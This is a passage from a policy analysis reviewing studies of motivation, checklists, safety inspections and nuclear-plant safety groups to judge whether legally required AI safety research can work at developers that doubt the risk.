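In the first experiment, students taking an IQ test did worse with a trivial payment than with none, but better with a decent one. In the second, even the larger payment did not raise more than no payment. Pairs of high-school pupils collecting for charity from door to door brought in an average of 239 shekels when they were unpaid, 154 when they were paid an amount equal to 1 percent of what they collected, and 219 when it was 10 percent. One plausible reason is that the charity already gave the pupils a reason to work, while the students had little reason to try hard on the IQ test.

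Dorner and Lancsar (2023), in *Don't pay the highly motivated too much*, studied this possibility with a varied sample of the general public. They predicted that crowding out would be less likely among people with low initial motivation, and in their title they advise against paying highly motivated people too much. In the worked example above, weak penalties suit neither kind of developer, because a sceptic needs a penalty large enough to matter and a committed developer may do better with praise and freedom.

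### Imposing a minimum

Unlike the experiments described so far, *The Hidden Costs of Control* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2006) included a required minimum. Each agent, a student in Zurich, had 120 points and could give any number of them to a principal, who received twice that amount. The principal first decided whether to set a minimum, which was 5, 10 or 20 points depending on the group. Before learning the principal's decision, agents stated what they would give in either case.

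| Minimum available | Average gift if the principal set it | Average gift if the principal left the agent free |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 12.2 | 25.1 |
| 10 points | 17.5 | 23.0 |
| 20 points | 25.4 | 26.7 |

Setting the lowest minimum halved the average gift. Agents said they gave less because they felt distrusted or resented the restriction. With a minimum of 20, the loss nearly disappeared because selfish agents had to give more, which made up for what the offended agents withheld.

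The averages combine two kinds of people. Someone who would have given 40 points may give 15 when the principal sets a minimum of 5, while someone who would have given nothing has to give 5. A developer sceptical of the risk is like the selfish agent, so a minimum can only raise the amount it contributes. But a minimum may lower contributions from developers that already do more than the law requires. A low minimum is the worst design for them because it implies distrust and adds very little, which is an argument against keeping a starting minimum of 5 percent for long.

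Later results largely conflict with this experiment, however. *Hidden costs of control* (Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner, 2012) repeated the versions with the low and medium minimums four times, with 476 student participants in all. Some agents still gave less when controlled, but the loss was usually too small to make control a bad choice for the principal. This smaller estimate deserves more weight because it comes from several samples rather than one.

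*Is There a Hidden Cost of Control in Naturally Occurring Markets?*, a field experiment with data from nearly 3,000 households, also found little evidence in real work for the original finding that control backfires. The workers responded to generosity, but they worked hardest when their reward depended on what they did.

To separate a dislike of being controlled from a wish to reward or punish the principal for how it treated them, Burdin, Halliday and Landini (2018), in *The hidden benefits of abstaining from control*, ran a version of their experiment in which a third party exerted the control instead of the principal. Their title suggests the second motive, that agents reward a principal who could have controlled them and chose not to. A legal requirement is similar to third-party control because the demand comes from outside the employment relationship. If that motive is the main mechanism,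 a law does less damage inside the company than the same order from a manager, because researchers have no reason to hold the legislature's decision against their employer. But the company also loses the chance to earn goodwill by doing without the rule.

### Quality and quantity

*Intrinsic Motivation and Extrinsic Incentives Jointly Predict Performance* (Cerasoli, Nicklin and Ford, 2014) examined performance itself, which is more directly relevant to the quality of research than whether people keep playing with a puzzle. It combined 183 samples from schools, workplaces and sport, with 212,468 people in total, and separated measures of quality (how good the work was) from measures of quantity (how much of it people did).

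Cerasoli and colleagues found that intrinsic motivation correlated with performance at between 0.21 and 0.45, depending on the circumstances, whether or not people also received incentives. When they considered intrinsic motivation and incentives together, intrinsic motivation accounted for more of the differences in quality, and incentives for more of the differences in quantity. Intrinsic motivation mattered less when the incentive depended directly on performance.

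This is the most direct support in psychology for the view that a spending rule will secure the amount of research more easily than its quality. With a correlation of 0.21 to 0.45 between motivation and performance, two teams that differed by two standard deviations in motivation would be expected to differ by about 0.4 to 0.9 standard deviations in performance. A fair number of people on the less motivated team would therefore still outperform the typical member of the more motivated one. That fits the weak claim about required research much better than the strong claim.

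These studies could overstate or understate the effect of belief on research quality. People who are good at a task tend to enjoy it, which inflates the correlation between enjoyment and performance. But most tasks in schools and workplaces have a clear goal, usually chosen by someone else. If lack of belief mainly leads researchers to pick questions that don't bear on the danger, a measure of how well they answered those questions would miss the loss.

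### Moving scientists to another topic

*The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) examines how funding affects scientists' choice of research question. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most public medical research in the country, normally lets scientists propose their own topics. It also sets money aside for topics it chooses and invites applications. Myers used these invitations to estimate how far scientists would move from their existing work in return for funding.

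Getting scientists to change direction even slightly took a substantial amount of money, measured by what an applicant could expect to receive. They applied mostly when the topic was already close to their own. Myers reads this as evidence of high switching costs, which could include the time needed to learn a new field and the loss of a lead over competitors, as well as preference.

He also found that the scientists who pursued the targeted grants were on the whole more productive, which may have more than offset the extra expense of steering them. So paying researchers to work on a topic they would not have chosen does not have to produce second-rate work.

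Much of this depends on which researchers change topics. The NIH attracts volunteers, so scientists who dislike a topic don't apply. A company that must fill a safety quota by the end of the year can reassign people, which avoids paying the price that Myers estimated, but they will still work slowly while they learn the field. A sceptical manager would also be tempted to reassign the staff whom the product teams would miss least, which would reverse the favourable selection in Myers's data.

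Switching research topics is probably easier in machine learning than in medicine. A biologist may have spent years building a laboratory around one organism, while an engineer who moves from training models to testing them for deception can keep much of the same code and computing tools. Learning which safety questions are worth asking presumably takes longer than learning to run the experiments.

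### Room to fail

In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) compared two ways of funding established life scientists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private American charity, funds people instead of projects, for five years at a time. Its first review is lenient, and scientists who lose their appointment get some time to find other money. A typical NIH grant is shorter, has deliverables set in advance and is hard to renew after a failure.

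The study followed 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed in the mid-1990s and compared them with 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes, weighted to resemble the HHMI group before the appointment. The HHMI scientists published an estimated 39 percent more articles than they would have without the appointment. For articles in the top 1 percent by citations, the estimated increase was 96 percent. The HHMI scientists also moved into newer topics and produced more articles that attracted fewer citations than any of their earlier work.

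A safety requirement with yearly deliverables would resemble the NIH grant. It would give the company good reason to choose projects that are certain to yield a report over those that may well find nothing, such as a search for hidden goals in a model. A rule that specified only the amount of compute would leave more room for projects that fail.

But HHMI can be lenient because it selects people who badly want to make discoveries. A team that doubts there is anything to discover would probably do less work if given the same freedom. The comparison also can't fully separate the effect of freedom from those of the other benefits of an HHMI appointment, such as more money and prestige, or from the institute's skill at spotting scientists who were about to do well.

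In *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (2013), Ederer and Manso removed the problem of selection by running an experiment in which participants managed a simulated lemonade stand for 20 rounds. Participants chose the location, recipe and price, and started with advice from a fictitious previous manager whose strategy was decent but not the best. One group received a fixed wage, another received half the profits from all 20 rounds, and a third received half the profits from only the last ten.

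The third contract rewarded eventual success without penalizing early failure. By the end, about 80 percent of participants under it were selling at the best location, compared with about 60 percent of those on a fixed wage and 40 percent of those who earned a share of profits from the start. This last group tended to stick with the advice and adjust the details. In another version of the experiment, the threat of early dismissal made participants explore less, and a severance payment reduced this effect.

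The participants in the lemonade experiment searched more widely because their contract rewarded it, not because they believed in the task. This is a serious problem for the view that only conviction produces open-ended research. However, such a contract needs a reliable measure of success at the end. Profit in round 20 shows whether the search succeeded, whereas a safety team's report that it found no hidden goals doesn't show how well the team searched. The contract becomes more usable where a regulator can plant a known flaw in a model and check whether the team finds it.

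### What drives industrial researchers

Scientists employed by companies are the group most similar to the staff of an AI developer. Sauermann and Cohen (2010), in *What Makes Them Tick?*, analysed survey data on more than 1,700 PhD scientists and engineers working in American firms. Respondents reported how much they valued various aspects of a job. Sauermann and Cohen used patent applications to measure innovative output.

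People who cared more about intellectual challenge, independence or money had more patents, while those who cared more about job security or responsibility tended to have fewer. Caring about money thus went with good performance, contrary to a simple reading of Deci.

Longer hours went with more patents, but hours explained little of the link between motives and patents. Researchers with different motives still differed in output when they worked the same hours, and Sauermann and Cohen attribute this to what they did with the time. A regulator that counted staff hours would therefore miss most of the difference in output linked to motives. The study is correlational, and patents are an odd measure of safety work, which companies may have little reason to patent.

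Challenge and independence are different motives from belief in the risk, but a sceptical developer can give its engineers interesting problems more easily than it can change their minds, so their enjoyment of the work is probably its most realistic source of good safety research. Enjoyment works best when the interesting problems are also the important ones, but some important work is dull, such as checking whether last month's safeguards still hold in this month's model.

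### A salaried researcher at an AI company

These findings need several adjustments before they apply to a machine learning researcher whose company assigns her to safety. The experiments varied payment, control or contracts. None gave the same compulsory research to people who believed in a hazard and people who didn't, then compared the results. The experiments can show whether compulsion destroys motivation, but they provide little evidence about how well people work if they had no motivation at the start.

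The length of an assignment may matter a great deal. Deci timed his puzzle solvers for minutes, and the newspaper and day-care studies lasted only a few months, while a research assignment can last for years. A researcher's annoyance at being reassigned might fade in a month. Over a longer period, she could come to regard the work as her own, or conclude from the company's indifference that it is pointless, and short experiments can't capture either change.

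The stakes in these experiments also differ from those an AI researcher faces. A dollar per puzzle can easily seem insulting or irrelevant, and the IQ experiment suggests that the effects of larger payments are closer to what ordinary economics predicts. An AI researcher's salary is large but mostly fixed, so her strongest incentive is probably career advancement. If leaders promote people who ship products, a safety assignment sets her back regardless of the safety budget the law requires, and she has reason to finish it quickly and move on.

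Professional researchers probably have more reason to do required work well than students in an experiment do. A student will never see the principal again and doesn't sign the result. A researcher has colleagues at other companies and may later want a job at one of those companies. If her employer has to publish the work, she has a personal reason to do it competently even if she thinks the risk is exaggerated. Her peers can judge the method far better than a regulator can, though they may not mind if the question was unlikely to produce unwelcome results.

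Finally, scientists choose their employers, and random assignment in an experiment removes that choice. Researchers who worry about catastrophe will tend to avoid or leave a company whose leaders dismiss it, so its staff may be even more sceptical than the profession as a whole. This sorting also limits resentment, because a researcher who hates her new assignment can resign, as an agent in Falk and Kosfeld's game could not. A sudden industry-wide requirement would make sorting less reliable. Every developer would need safety researchers at once, and those who believe in the risk could choose companies they expected to act on their findings. A sceptical developer would have to pay them a large premium or assign the work to its existing staff.

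## Trials and natural experiments with imposed safety work

Governments and researchers have imposed safety work on hospitals and workplaces and then tracked deaths, infections or injuries. The results offer evidence about whether imposed work makes an organisation safer, which experiments with puzzles and small payments can't show. None of these studies asked managers beforehand whether they believed in the hazard. But in several, the managers had not chosen the work, so their position was fairly similar to that of a developer under a legal requirement.

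### Surgical checklists in Ontario and South Carolina

A surgical safety checklist is a short list of points that an operating team confirms together, such as the patient's identity and the planned procedure. In a 2009 study of selected teams in eight countries, the in-hospital death rate fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent after the teams adopted the World Health Organization's 19-item version. Hospitals around the world quickly adopted the checklist.

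From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required every hospital to report publicly how often it used a surgical safety checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared operations over three months before and three months after each hospital introduced its checklist. The ministry mandated only the reporting, but all the hospitals in the study had introduced a checklist by September 2010.

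Researchers from Harvard and South Carolina's hospital association invited every hospital in the state to join a voluntary twelve-step programme (*WHO Surgical Safety Checklist reduces postsurgical deaths*, Becker's ASC Review). The steps included winning the staff's active support (*What's New in the Patient Safety World*, Patient Safety Solutions). Alex Haynes and colleagues published the evaluation in 2017, and Mathias (2017) summarises its figures.

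| | Ontario | South Carolina |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | Compulsory public reporting of use | Voluntary twelve-step programme |
| Hospitals | 101 | 14 that completed the programme, 44 others |
| Patients | About 216,000 procedures, 61 percent of them without a hospital stay | Inpatients only; the 14 hospitals did about 40 percent of the state's inpatient surgery |
| Period | From six months before to six months after introduction | 2010 to 2013 |
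| Death rate before and after | 0.71% → 0.65% | 3.38% → 2.84% in the 14 hospitals; 3.50% → 3.71% in the others |

Ontario's decline was small enough to be due to chance, and complications hardly changed, from 3.86 to 3.82 percent. In South Carolina, deaths were 22 percent lower in the hospitals that completed the programme than in the others. The surgeon Atul Gawande, who worked on the South Carolina programme, said in Medical Xpress (2017) that checklists can save many lives, but not if teams treat them as a box to tick.

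### Other reasons for the difference

The Ontario and South Carolina results are closer than they look. Many of Ontario's patients had minor procedures, such as eye operations, so its inpatients are a fairer match for South Carolina's. Their death rate fell from 1.71 to 1.58 percent, a relative decline of 8 percent, compared with 16 percent in the 14 South Carolina hospitals. The rest of South Carolina's 22 percent comes from comparing those hospitals with the others, where deaths rose. Ontario's estimate is also imprecise. The odds of death were 9 percent lower after the checklist, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 20 percent lower to 3 percent higher. That range rules out a halving of deaths, as in the 2009 study, but still allows for a worthwhile benefit.

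Self-selection probably inflates the South Carolina result. Becker's Hospital Review reports that death rates in the two groups of hospitals had followed similar trends before the programme, which is reassuring. But a hospital that can finish a twelve-step programme may well also be improving its surgery in other ways. Cardiovascular Business reports that the study compared hospitals that had completed the programme by the end of 2013 with those that had not, so any hospital that started and gave up would be counted in the comparison group.

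The Ontario study might have been too short to detect a benefit that took years to develop. Urbach and colleagues got similar results with longer and shorter periods, but none was as long as the South Carolina study's follow-up. They also had no comparison group. Surgical results tend to improve over time, so even the small improvement in Ontario may not have come from the checklist.

Hospitals may also have ticked the checklist without performing it. After June 2010, Ontario hospitals reported using it in at least 98 percent of operations, but a nurse at the same hospital usually made that judgment. The Hospitalist covered an editorial by the patient-safety researcher Lucian Leape under the headline *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*. Urbach and colleagues describe a Dutch hospital where teams fully completed a compulsory checklist in only 39 percent of operations. The odds of death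 there fell only among patients whose teams completed it. Much of that difference is probably due to selection, since teams in emergencies are more likely both to skip the checklist and to lose the patient.

In Ontario, 97 of the 101 hospitals ran some kind of training or special programme, though the ministry did not require formal team training. Even thorough preparation does not guarantee fewer deaths. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved by the World Health Organization Surgical Safety Checklist*, a review of 25 studies, includes an American study in which hospital staff received team training, monitoring and coaching. The death rate went from 0.9 to 1.0 percent, while infections after bowel surgery fell by about half.

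Urbach and colleagues tested for enthusiasm by comparing early and late adopters of the checklist, on the assumption that keen hospitals would adopt it early. The early adopters did no better. This measure is crude, because more than a third of the hospitals started in the same month and a hospital may start early because its administration is efficient. Still, it is the only direct test of enthusiasm in either place. The Ontario study is therefore good evidence that a reporting duty can produce almost perfect records without a detectable benefit, but much weaker evidence that a lack of belief was the reason.

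### Safety rounds by senior managers

A randomised trial avoids the problem of volunteers. In *The Effectiveness of Management-By-Walking-Around*, Tucker and Singer (2013) randomly selected 24 of 92 American hospitals that had joined a safety survey. Senior managers at those 24 were to visit wards and watch the work, hold meetings where staff could raise safety problems, and decide what to do about them. The programme lasted 18 months, and 20 hospitals completed it. Of the other 68 hospitals, 48 answered the final survey.

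On average, the programme backfired. It lowered nurses' ratings of improvement in quality and safety by 0.17 points on a five-point scale, relative to the comparison hospitals. Hospitals would not share their records of safety incidents, so Tucker and Singer had to rely on opinions, and the trial can't show whether patients came to more harm.

Earlier reports on such rounds were more encouraging, probably because the results came from the most enthusiastic hospitals. Tucker and Singer mention a programme that seven hospitals started. Only two kept it up for three years, and those two reported a better safety climate. Nobody reported how the programme affected the five that stopped.

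Within the trial, ratings depended on what managers did about the problems they heard about. In one ward, the medication room was too small for two nurses to work in at once. After a senior manager watched them struggle, managers and staff agreed to move the room, and the average rating rose from 3.6 to 4.7. In one emergency department, a manager spent an entire meeting asking staff to rank their problems, which left no time to discuss solutions. The department solved none of the problems, and its rating fell from 4.4 to 3.0.

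Ratings improved more where senior managers took responsibility for getting a larger share of the problems fixed. Taking responsibility is a fair sign of buy-in, since it commits a manager's time and authority. The trial therefore comes close to the comparison needed to test the weak claim, because it imposed one programme on managers with different levels of buy-in. But Tucker and Singer randomised only the programme, not how much responsibility managers took, so the managers who took more may also have run better hospitals.

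Their explanation is that staff care about action and resent being asked for ideas that nobody acts on. Stories from the wards support this, but the data only partly support it. Work areas reported 19 problems on average and acted on 11, and the share they acted on had no clear relation to the change in ratings. Ratings improved more where a larger share of the solved problems were easy, but solving the most serious problems made no clear difference.

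Tucker and Singer also cite 1965 research by Miles, which found that programmes inviting suggestions from staff failed when managers thought they were useful only for raising morale, and succeeded when managers thought the ideas themselves were useful. Singer later said in Relias Media's *Popularity of safety walks surges* that a hospital that will not commit to safety rounds should do something else, because asking about problems and then ignoring them harms its safety culture. A sceptical AI developer that had to collect safety findings and then ignored them would run the same risk with its researchers.

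### Bloodstream infections in Michigan and England

Intensive-care staff often place a catheter called a central line in a large vein, and bacteria can enter the blood through it. A Michigan programme set out to reduce these infections, and the average rate fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 days of catheter use after 16 to 18 months, according to an abstract quoted in The Incidental Economist's *Why didn't checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?*

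*Explaining Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Bosk and colleagues, 2011) gives possible reasons, worked out afterwards, for the programme's success. They include a commitment to doing better, but also "hard edges" and the use of infection data as a "disciplinary force", so even this popular example of willing improvement involved pressure. Peter Pronovost, who led the Michigan work, co-wrote the paper, and it is easier to find reasons for a success once it has happened.

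England then tried to repeat the result in more than 200 intensive-care units with a programme called Matching Michigan. Infections fell, but the American patient-safety site PSNet (2013) reports that they fell at a similar rate in units outside the programme. *Explaining Matching Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues, 2013) is an ethnographic study of the English units, based on observing and interviewing people where they work. It starts from the observation that many improvement programmes do no better than the existing trend, and that promising ones often fail to deliver the same results elsewhere.

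English staff may have followed the programme half-heartedly if they saw it as someone else's project. But poor reception can't be the whole explanation, because infections also fell in units without the programme. If units everywhere were already taking the same precautions, even an enthusiastic unit had little left to gain. The English result also casts some doubt on the Michigan figures, which compare infection rates before and after the programme. In England, the same comparison would have made the programme look responsible for an improvement that happened without it.

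### Random workplace inspections

The best evidence that compulsion works comes from factories and other dangerous workplaces. Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety regulator, Cal/OSHA, randomly selected some firms in high-risk industries for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar ones that the regulator had not selected. Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4 percent and the cost of injury claims by 26 percent, and the effect seemed to last at least five years. They did not measurably reduce firms' sales, employment or chances of survival.

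The researchers used insurance claims instead of employers' injury logs because inspectors often make firms keep fuller logs, so recorded injuries can rise after an inspection even if actual injuries don't. A regulator that counted the problems an AI developer reported would face the same difficulty, because better research would find more problems and make the developer look more dangerous.

Levine also explained why voluntary schemes are hard to judge. A federal scheme for model employers admits only firms with injury rates below their industry's average. Even if its methods did nothing, some firms that tried them would have fewer injuries by luck. Only those firms could join, so the scheme would seem to have made its members safer. South Carolina did not select its hospitals by their death rates, but the example shows that voluntary programmes can easily look better than they are.

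The California study was not quite a randomised trial. The researchers could not identify the full list from which the regulator had drawn its firms, so they chose comparison firms by industry, region and size. Inspectors also had some discretion over which of the selected firms they visited. For these reasons, the Department of Labor rated the causal evidence as moderate in a review, though it was confident that inspections account for at least part of the decline.

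A larger federal study covered 13,251 workplaces between 2001 and 2010 and used a true lottery to select which ones to inspect. Arnold Ventures, the foundation that funded it, reports that selection for inspection reduced serious injuries by 3 percent over about four years, which narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). This figure is conservative because inspectors never reached about a fifth of the selected workplaces and visited about a quarter of the unselected ones within three years. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, estimate that each inspection prevented 9 percent of serious injuries over five years. The 3 percent figure comes from the analysis the researchers had committed to in advance, so the true effect may well be smaller than the California study's estimate.

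Even a modest effect is strong evidence against the claim that safety work without buy-in is worthless. These employers did not ask for an inspection, and on average their workplaces became safer. But if half of the firms were glad to learn about a hazard they had missed, those firms could have produced most of the improvement while the sceptics did very little.

### Why compulsion can work without belief

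A saw guard, like a guard rail, protects workers whatever their employer thinks of it, because outsiders handle most of what the four tests of research quality cover. The regulator has already decided that saws are dangerous, the inspector checks for missing guards and cites them, and the threat of a penalty makes the employer fit them. A required research programme would leave most of these tasks to the developer.

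If inspections worked only in this way, they would mainly prevent the injuries that the cited rules address. Mendeloff and Gray (2005), in *Inside the Black Box*, tested this with injury records from American manufacturing plants between 1992 and 1998. In plants with fewer than 250 workers, inspections that led to a penalty reduced injuries from exertion, such as lifting, by about 10 percent over four years, although no specific federal standard covered exertion. These inspections had no clear effect on injuries from being caught in equipment, which machine-guard rules do cover. Citations for missing protective equipment worked much as the saw example suggests, cutting eye injuries by about a quarter.

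Mendeloff and Gray conclude that a penalty often leads managers to pay more attention to safety in general. Some firms may instead have moved injured workers to lighter duties, which would keep their injuries out of the count of injuries with days off work. The difference between regulated and unregulated injuries was also too small to be statistically reliable. But if Mendeloff and Gray's interpretation is right, inspections succeed partly because they create some buy-in, and a research requirement might also create some at a developer that had never thought hard about the risk.

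We should expect less from AI companies for two reasons. First, Mendeloff and Gray found no overall effect of penalty inspections in plants with 250 or more workers, and the leading AI developers are much larger. Second, AI developers can't see the benefit of compliance as employers can. Levine estimates that an inspection saves an employer and its insurer between $98,000 and $197,000 over five years, though most of this estimate rests on executives' guesses about the indirect costs of injuries. A sceptical employer who complies may change his mind after noticing fewer accidents and lower premiums, but a developer that thinks catastrophe is very unlikely will see no catastrophe whether its research is good or bad.

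### How far an inspector could check the work

The programmes differ in how much of the necessary work an outsider could see.

| Imposed or organised work | What an outsider could check | What was left to staff and managers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace inspections | Guards, protective equipment and other physical conditions | Attention to hazards outside the rules | 3 to 9 percent fewer injuries |
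| Infection programmes | Infection rates, if units count them in the same way | Care with every patient | Large decline in Michigan; no gain over the trend in England |
| Ontario checklists | Whether the hospital recorded a completed list | Whether the team really discussed each point | No clear effect |
| Safety rounds | Visits, meetings and lists of problems | Whether managers meant to solve the problems | Slightly worse ratings by nurses |

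Results were generally better where outsiders could check more, but four cases that differ in many other ways can't establish a rule. England is an exception, since infections are easier to count than most things in medicine. The gap between inspections and checklists is also less clear than it looks in the table, because Ontario's estimate of 9 percent lower odds of death is about as large as the decline in injuries in California. The California result is more convincing mainly because it had a comparison group and a narrower margin of error.

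These cases support compulsory AI safety work most strongly for standard tests of known dangers. A regulator can specify the test and send its own staff to repeat it, as Cal/OSHA sends inspectors into factories. It should not rely on developers to report their own compliance, because self-reported compliance in the Ontario case was nearly perfect but gave the public very little information.

Open-ended research is more like the safety rounds, because most of its value depends on what people do after the visible part is over. It is probably even harder to check, since researchers who study a model's goals may not know what they are looking for, while nurses could at least name the problems on their ward. Duties to search for problems that no one has specified, such as those of safety review groups at nuclear plants, resemble this research more closely than guards or checklists do.

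A regulator could require a named executive to respond publicly to each finding, which would make some of the follow-through visible. The safety-rounds trial modestly supports this idea, but it also shows how an executive who doubts the risk could satisfy the rule by fixing easy problems. Managers in the trial gained the most approval where they solved easy problems, and got no clear credit for solving the most serious ones.

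## Comparisons between sites and surveys of management commitment

American nuclear power offers a close precedent for required AI safety research. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, investigators concluded that the industry had failed to learn from similar events at other plants. In September 1980 the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), responded by requiring every newly licensed plant to have an independent safety engineering group. *Implementing Externally Induced Innovations* (Marcus, 1988) examines how plants responded to this rule.

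The group had five full-time engineers, who examined incidents at their own plant and similar ones and recommended ways to prevent them. They worked on site but reported to someone elsewhere in the company who was not responsible for producing power. A group could cost more than half a million dollars a year, and the industry had not asked for these groups. The rule set the amount of effort, as a minimum share of compute would, and left the engineers to work out what was wrong.

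### How thirteen plants responded

The United States had 72 licensed nuclear plants in 1981. For 24 of them, Marcus and his team compared the administrative rules each plant had agreed with the NRC to the NRC's standard text. The 24 were all six plants licensed since the accident and 18 others picked at random. In 1982 the team held 80 interviews with safety review staff at 13 of the 24 plants, including the six new ones. The interviews showed that the documents were often incomplete or wrong, so the analysis covers only those 13 plants.

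Marcus called a plant rule-bound if its arrangements matched the NRC's standard text, and autonomous if it had adapted them. Several members of the team classified the plants independently, then checked the results with NRC officials and the plants' own staff. Five plants came out as rule-bound and eight as autonomous. (The text once gives nine autonomous plants, but its categories and tables give eight.)

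| Response | Plants | Group compulsory? | What the plant did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obedience (rule-bound) | 2 | Yes | Set up exactly the group that the NRC described |
| Incremental adjustment (rule-bound) | 3 | No | Added subcommittees to its part-time safety groups, or one full-time post |
| Modification (autonomous) | 2 | Yes | Began to build a company-wide nuclear safety department under a vice-president |
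| Combination (autonomous) | 2 | Yes | Added the five engineers to its quality assurance staff |
| Planning (autonomous) | 2 | No | Designed its own system and began to staff it |
| Anticipation (autonomous) | 2 | No | Set up a similar group because managers thought it necessary |

The sharpest contrast is between the two plants that obeyed and the two that anticipated. At the obedient plants, the safety engineers worked in a temporary building in the car park and needed visitors' badges to enter the plant. Staff told the research team that nobody had defined the safety group's role well and that the group was unlikely to have much effect. A plant manager pointed to a huge stack of the engineers' recommendations in the corner of his office and held his thumb and forefinger about a quarter of an inch apart to show how many the plant had acted on.

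At the plants that had voluntarily set up a group, safety managers said its members had years of operating experience and understood what was possible. These plants accepted and promptly carried out the group's recommendations.

The groups were nearly identical on paper, with five engineers on site who reported to the corporate office. An inspector who checked only their number and reporting line would have passed all four plants. The obedient plants clearly failed the last of the four tests of research quality, because almost nobody acted on the findings.

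The engineers' advice may have stayed in the stack because it was poor, rather than because managers did not believe in the risk. The industry was short of skilled people at the time, so a plant that had to find five engineers quickly may have hired weak ones. Poor advice would not explain the visitors' badges, though, which suggest that managers never regarded the engineers as part of the plant. The favourable account of the other two plants also came from their own safety managers, who had reason to speak well of the groups.

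### Did following the rule to the letter do harm?

Marcus measured safety mainly by the events that plants had to report to the NRC, especially those caused by human error, such as failing to follow a procedure. In 1982 the rule-bound plants averaged 34.0 human-error events each and the autonomous plants averaged 11.1. Both groups generated about 60 percent of the power they could have, so idle reactors do not explain the difference. The type of reactor probably doesn't explain it either. Marcus's companion paper, *Responses to Externally Induced Innovation* (1988), compares eight large reactors of one type from one manufacturer. The four rule-bound reactors averaged 112 events of all kinds in 1982, and the four autonomous ones averaged 48.5.

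But the rule-bound plants had a worse record to begin with. The companion paper gives the average number of events of all kinds over three years, and Marcus treats 1981 as the year before the new arrangements took effect.

| | 1981 | 1982 | 1983 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-bound plants | 92.6 | 109.2 | 98.6 |
| Autonomous plants | 49.4 | 45.3 | 56.0 |
| Gap | 43.2 | 63.9 | 42.6 |

The gap widened by about half in 1982, then returned to its original size. If how a plant responded had made a lasting difference to its safety, the gap should have stayed wider than in 1981.

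Marcus reads the figures more favourably, using regressions that control for a plant's 1981 record. Being rule-bound was associated with about 40 more events in 1982, a statistically significant difference (t = 2.31). The estimate for 1983 was about 42, but it was less precise and not significant (t = 1.82). In the 1983 regression, the estimated effect of a plant's earlier record is almost zero, so almost all of the gap is attributed to the plant's response. These two effects are hard to separate with only 13 plants and a correlation of 0.75 between response and earlier record. Marcus concedes that he cannot completely separate them and that the analysis does not establish causality.

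The threefold difference in human-error events is even harder to interpret. The NRC changed its definition of these events between 1981 and 1982, so there is no comparable figure for the earlier year, and much of the difference may have existed before the rule. The two papers also give different standard deviations for these events, although the difference between the groups is significant whichever are used.

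Another difficulty is that the plants reported their own events, and Marcus points out that some plants report more readily than others. A plant that follows every rule strictly might well report every event too, and would then look more dangerous than it was. Significant events, in which a major safety system had a serious deficiency, are presumably harder to leave out. The rule-bound plants averaged 4.4 of these and the autonomous plants 3.5, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

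The autonomous plants were also about four years older on average and belonged to more profitable utilities. The difference in human-error events remained after Marcus controlled for age, profit, size and debt, but thirteen plants are very few for a regression with six explanatory variables.

### Adapting a rule is not the same as believing in it

Marcus's categories describe what plants did with the rule, so they are only a rough guide to what managers believed. The two plants that anticipated the rule are the clearest cases of buy-in, because they spent money on a group that nobody had required. The two that added the engineers to their quality assurance staff are much less clear, because the NRC wanted engineers who would challenge existing procedures, and quality assurance traditionally enforced the rules. Marcus classifies these plants as autonomous, but a manager who thought the rule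 pointless might also have put the engineers there to limit its effect.

Only six of the 13 plants were required to have the group. Two of them obeyed and four adapted. Marcus reports event counts for the five rule-bound plants together and the eight autonomous plants together, so his figures can't show how those six differed from each other.

The study includes one outside measure of management commitment. NRC staff rated how closely management attended to safety, from 1 ("aggressive") through 2 ("adequate") to 3 ("weaknesses are evident"). The rule-bound plants averaged 1.9 and the autonomous plants 1.6, a difference that could again be due to chance. The NRC later dropped these ratings, largely because they depended on impressions from fairly brief visits. Still, if managers at the rule-bound plants had generally not cared about safety, one would expect a larger difference.

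The study is therefore weak evidence that buy-in reduces accidents. It is better evidence that a company can fully meet a staffing requirement and still waste nearly all the work, because the observations of the car park and the stack of paper do not depend on a regression. Two plants are too few to show how common this is.

### The vicious circle

Marcus proposes that a plant's safety record and its response to rules reinforce each other. A plant with many unsafe events attracts attention from the regulator, which becomes less willing to approve exceptions. Its managers feel they have little latitude and carry out each rule exactly as written, which also protects them from blame if something goes wrong. But staff who only follow instructions understand the system less well and care less about the outcome, so events continue and the regulator stays strict. Managers at a plant with a good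 record have more discretion and adapt the rules to the plant's own conditions, and its record stays good.

The first half of the circle, from safety to the response, is well supported, because the number of events in 1981 correctly predicted how 11 of the 13 plants would respond. The second half, from the response back to safety, depends on the doubtful regressions.

Marcus concludes that the most dangerous plants were the least likely to benefit from the rule, and that they would probably improve if regulators gave them more freedom. He also warns regulators to be wary of companies that obey the law strictly, since they may be doing so in "bad faith". He argues that people at the plant know more about local conditions than the regulator does. Like Gagné and Deci, he also argues that autonomy makes them more willing to accept a demand.

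Marcus's data don't support the advice to loosen control of weak plants. The autonomous plants had earned their freedom with a good record, so they were probably well run already, and Marcus had no case of a badly run plant that was given the same freedom. An AI company whose leaders doubt the risk could use such freedom to merge its safety researchers into product testing, much as two of the plants merged their engineers into quality assurance.

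A regulator would also struggle to decide which AI developers had earned discretion. The NRC could count unsafe events, though imperfectly, but counting the problems that AI developers report would penalise those that search hardest for them.

A rule could instead cover more of what separated the obedient plants from the anticipating ones. The NRC specified how many engineers there should be and whom they should report to, but it could also have required that they work inside the plant. The equivalent for an AI developer would be to give safety researchers access to the newest models and to the people who train them. This access would not make a manager value the research, but it would make the researchers harder to shut out.

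### How researchers measure commitment

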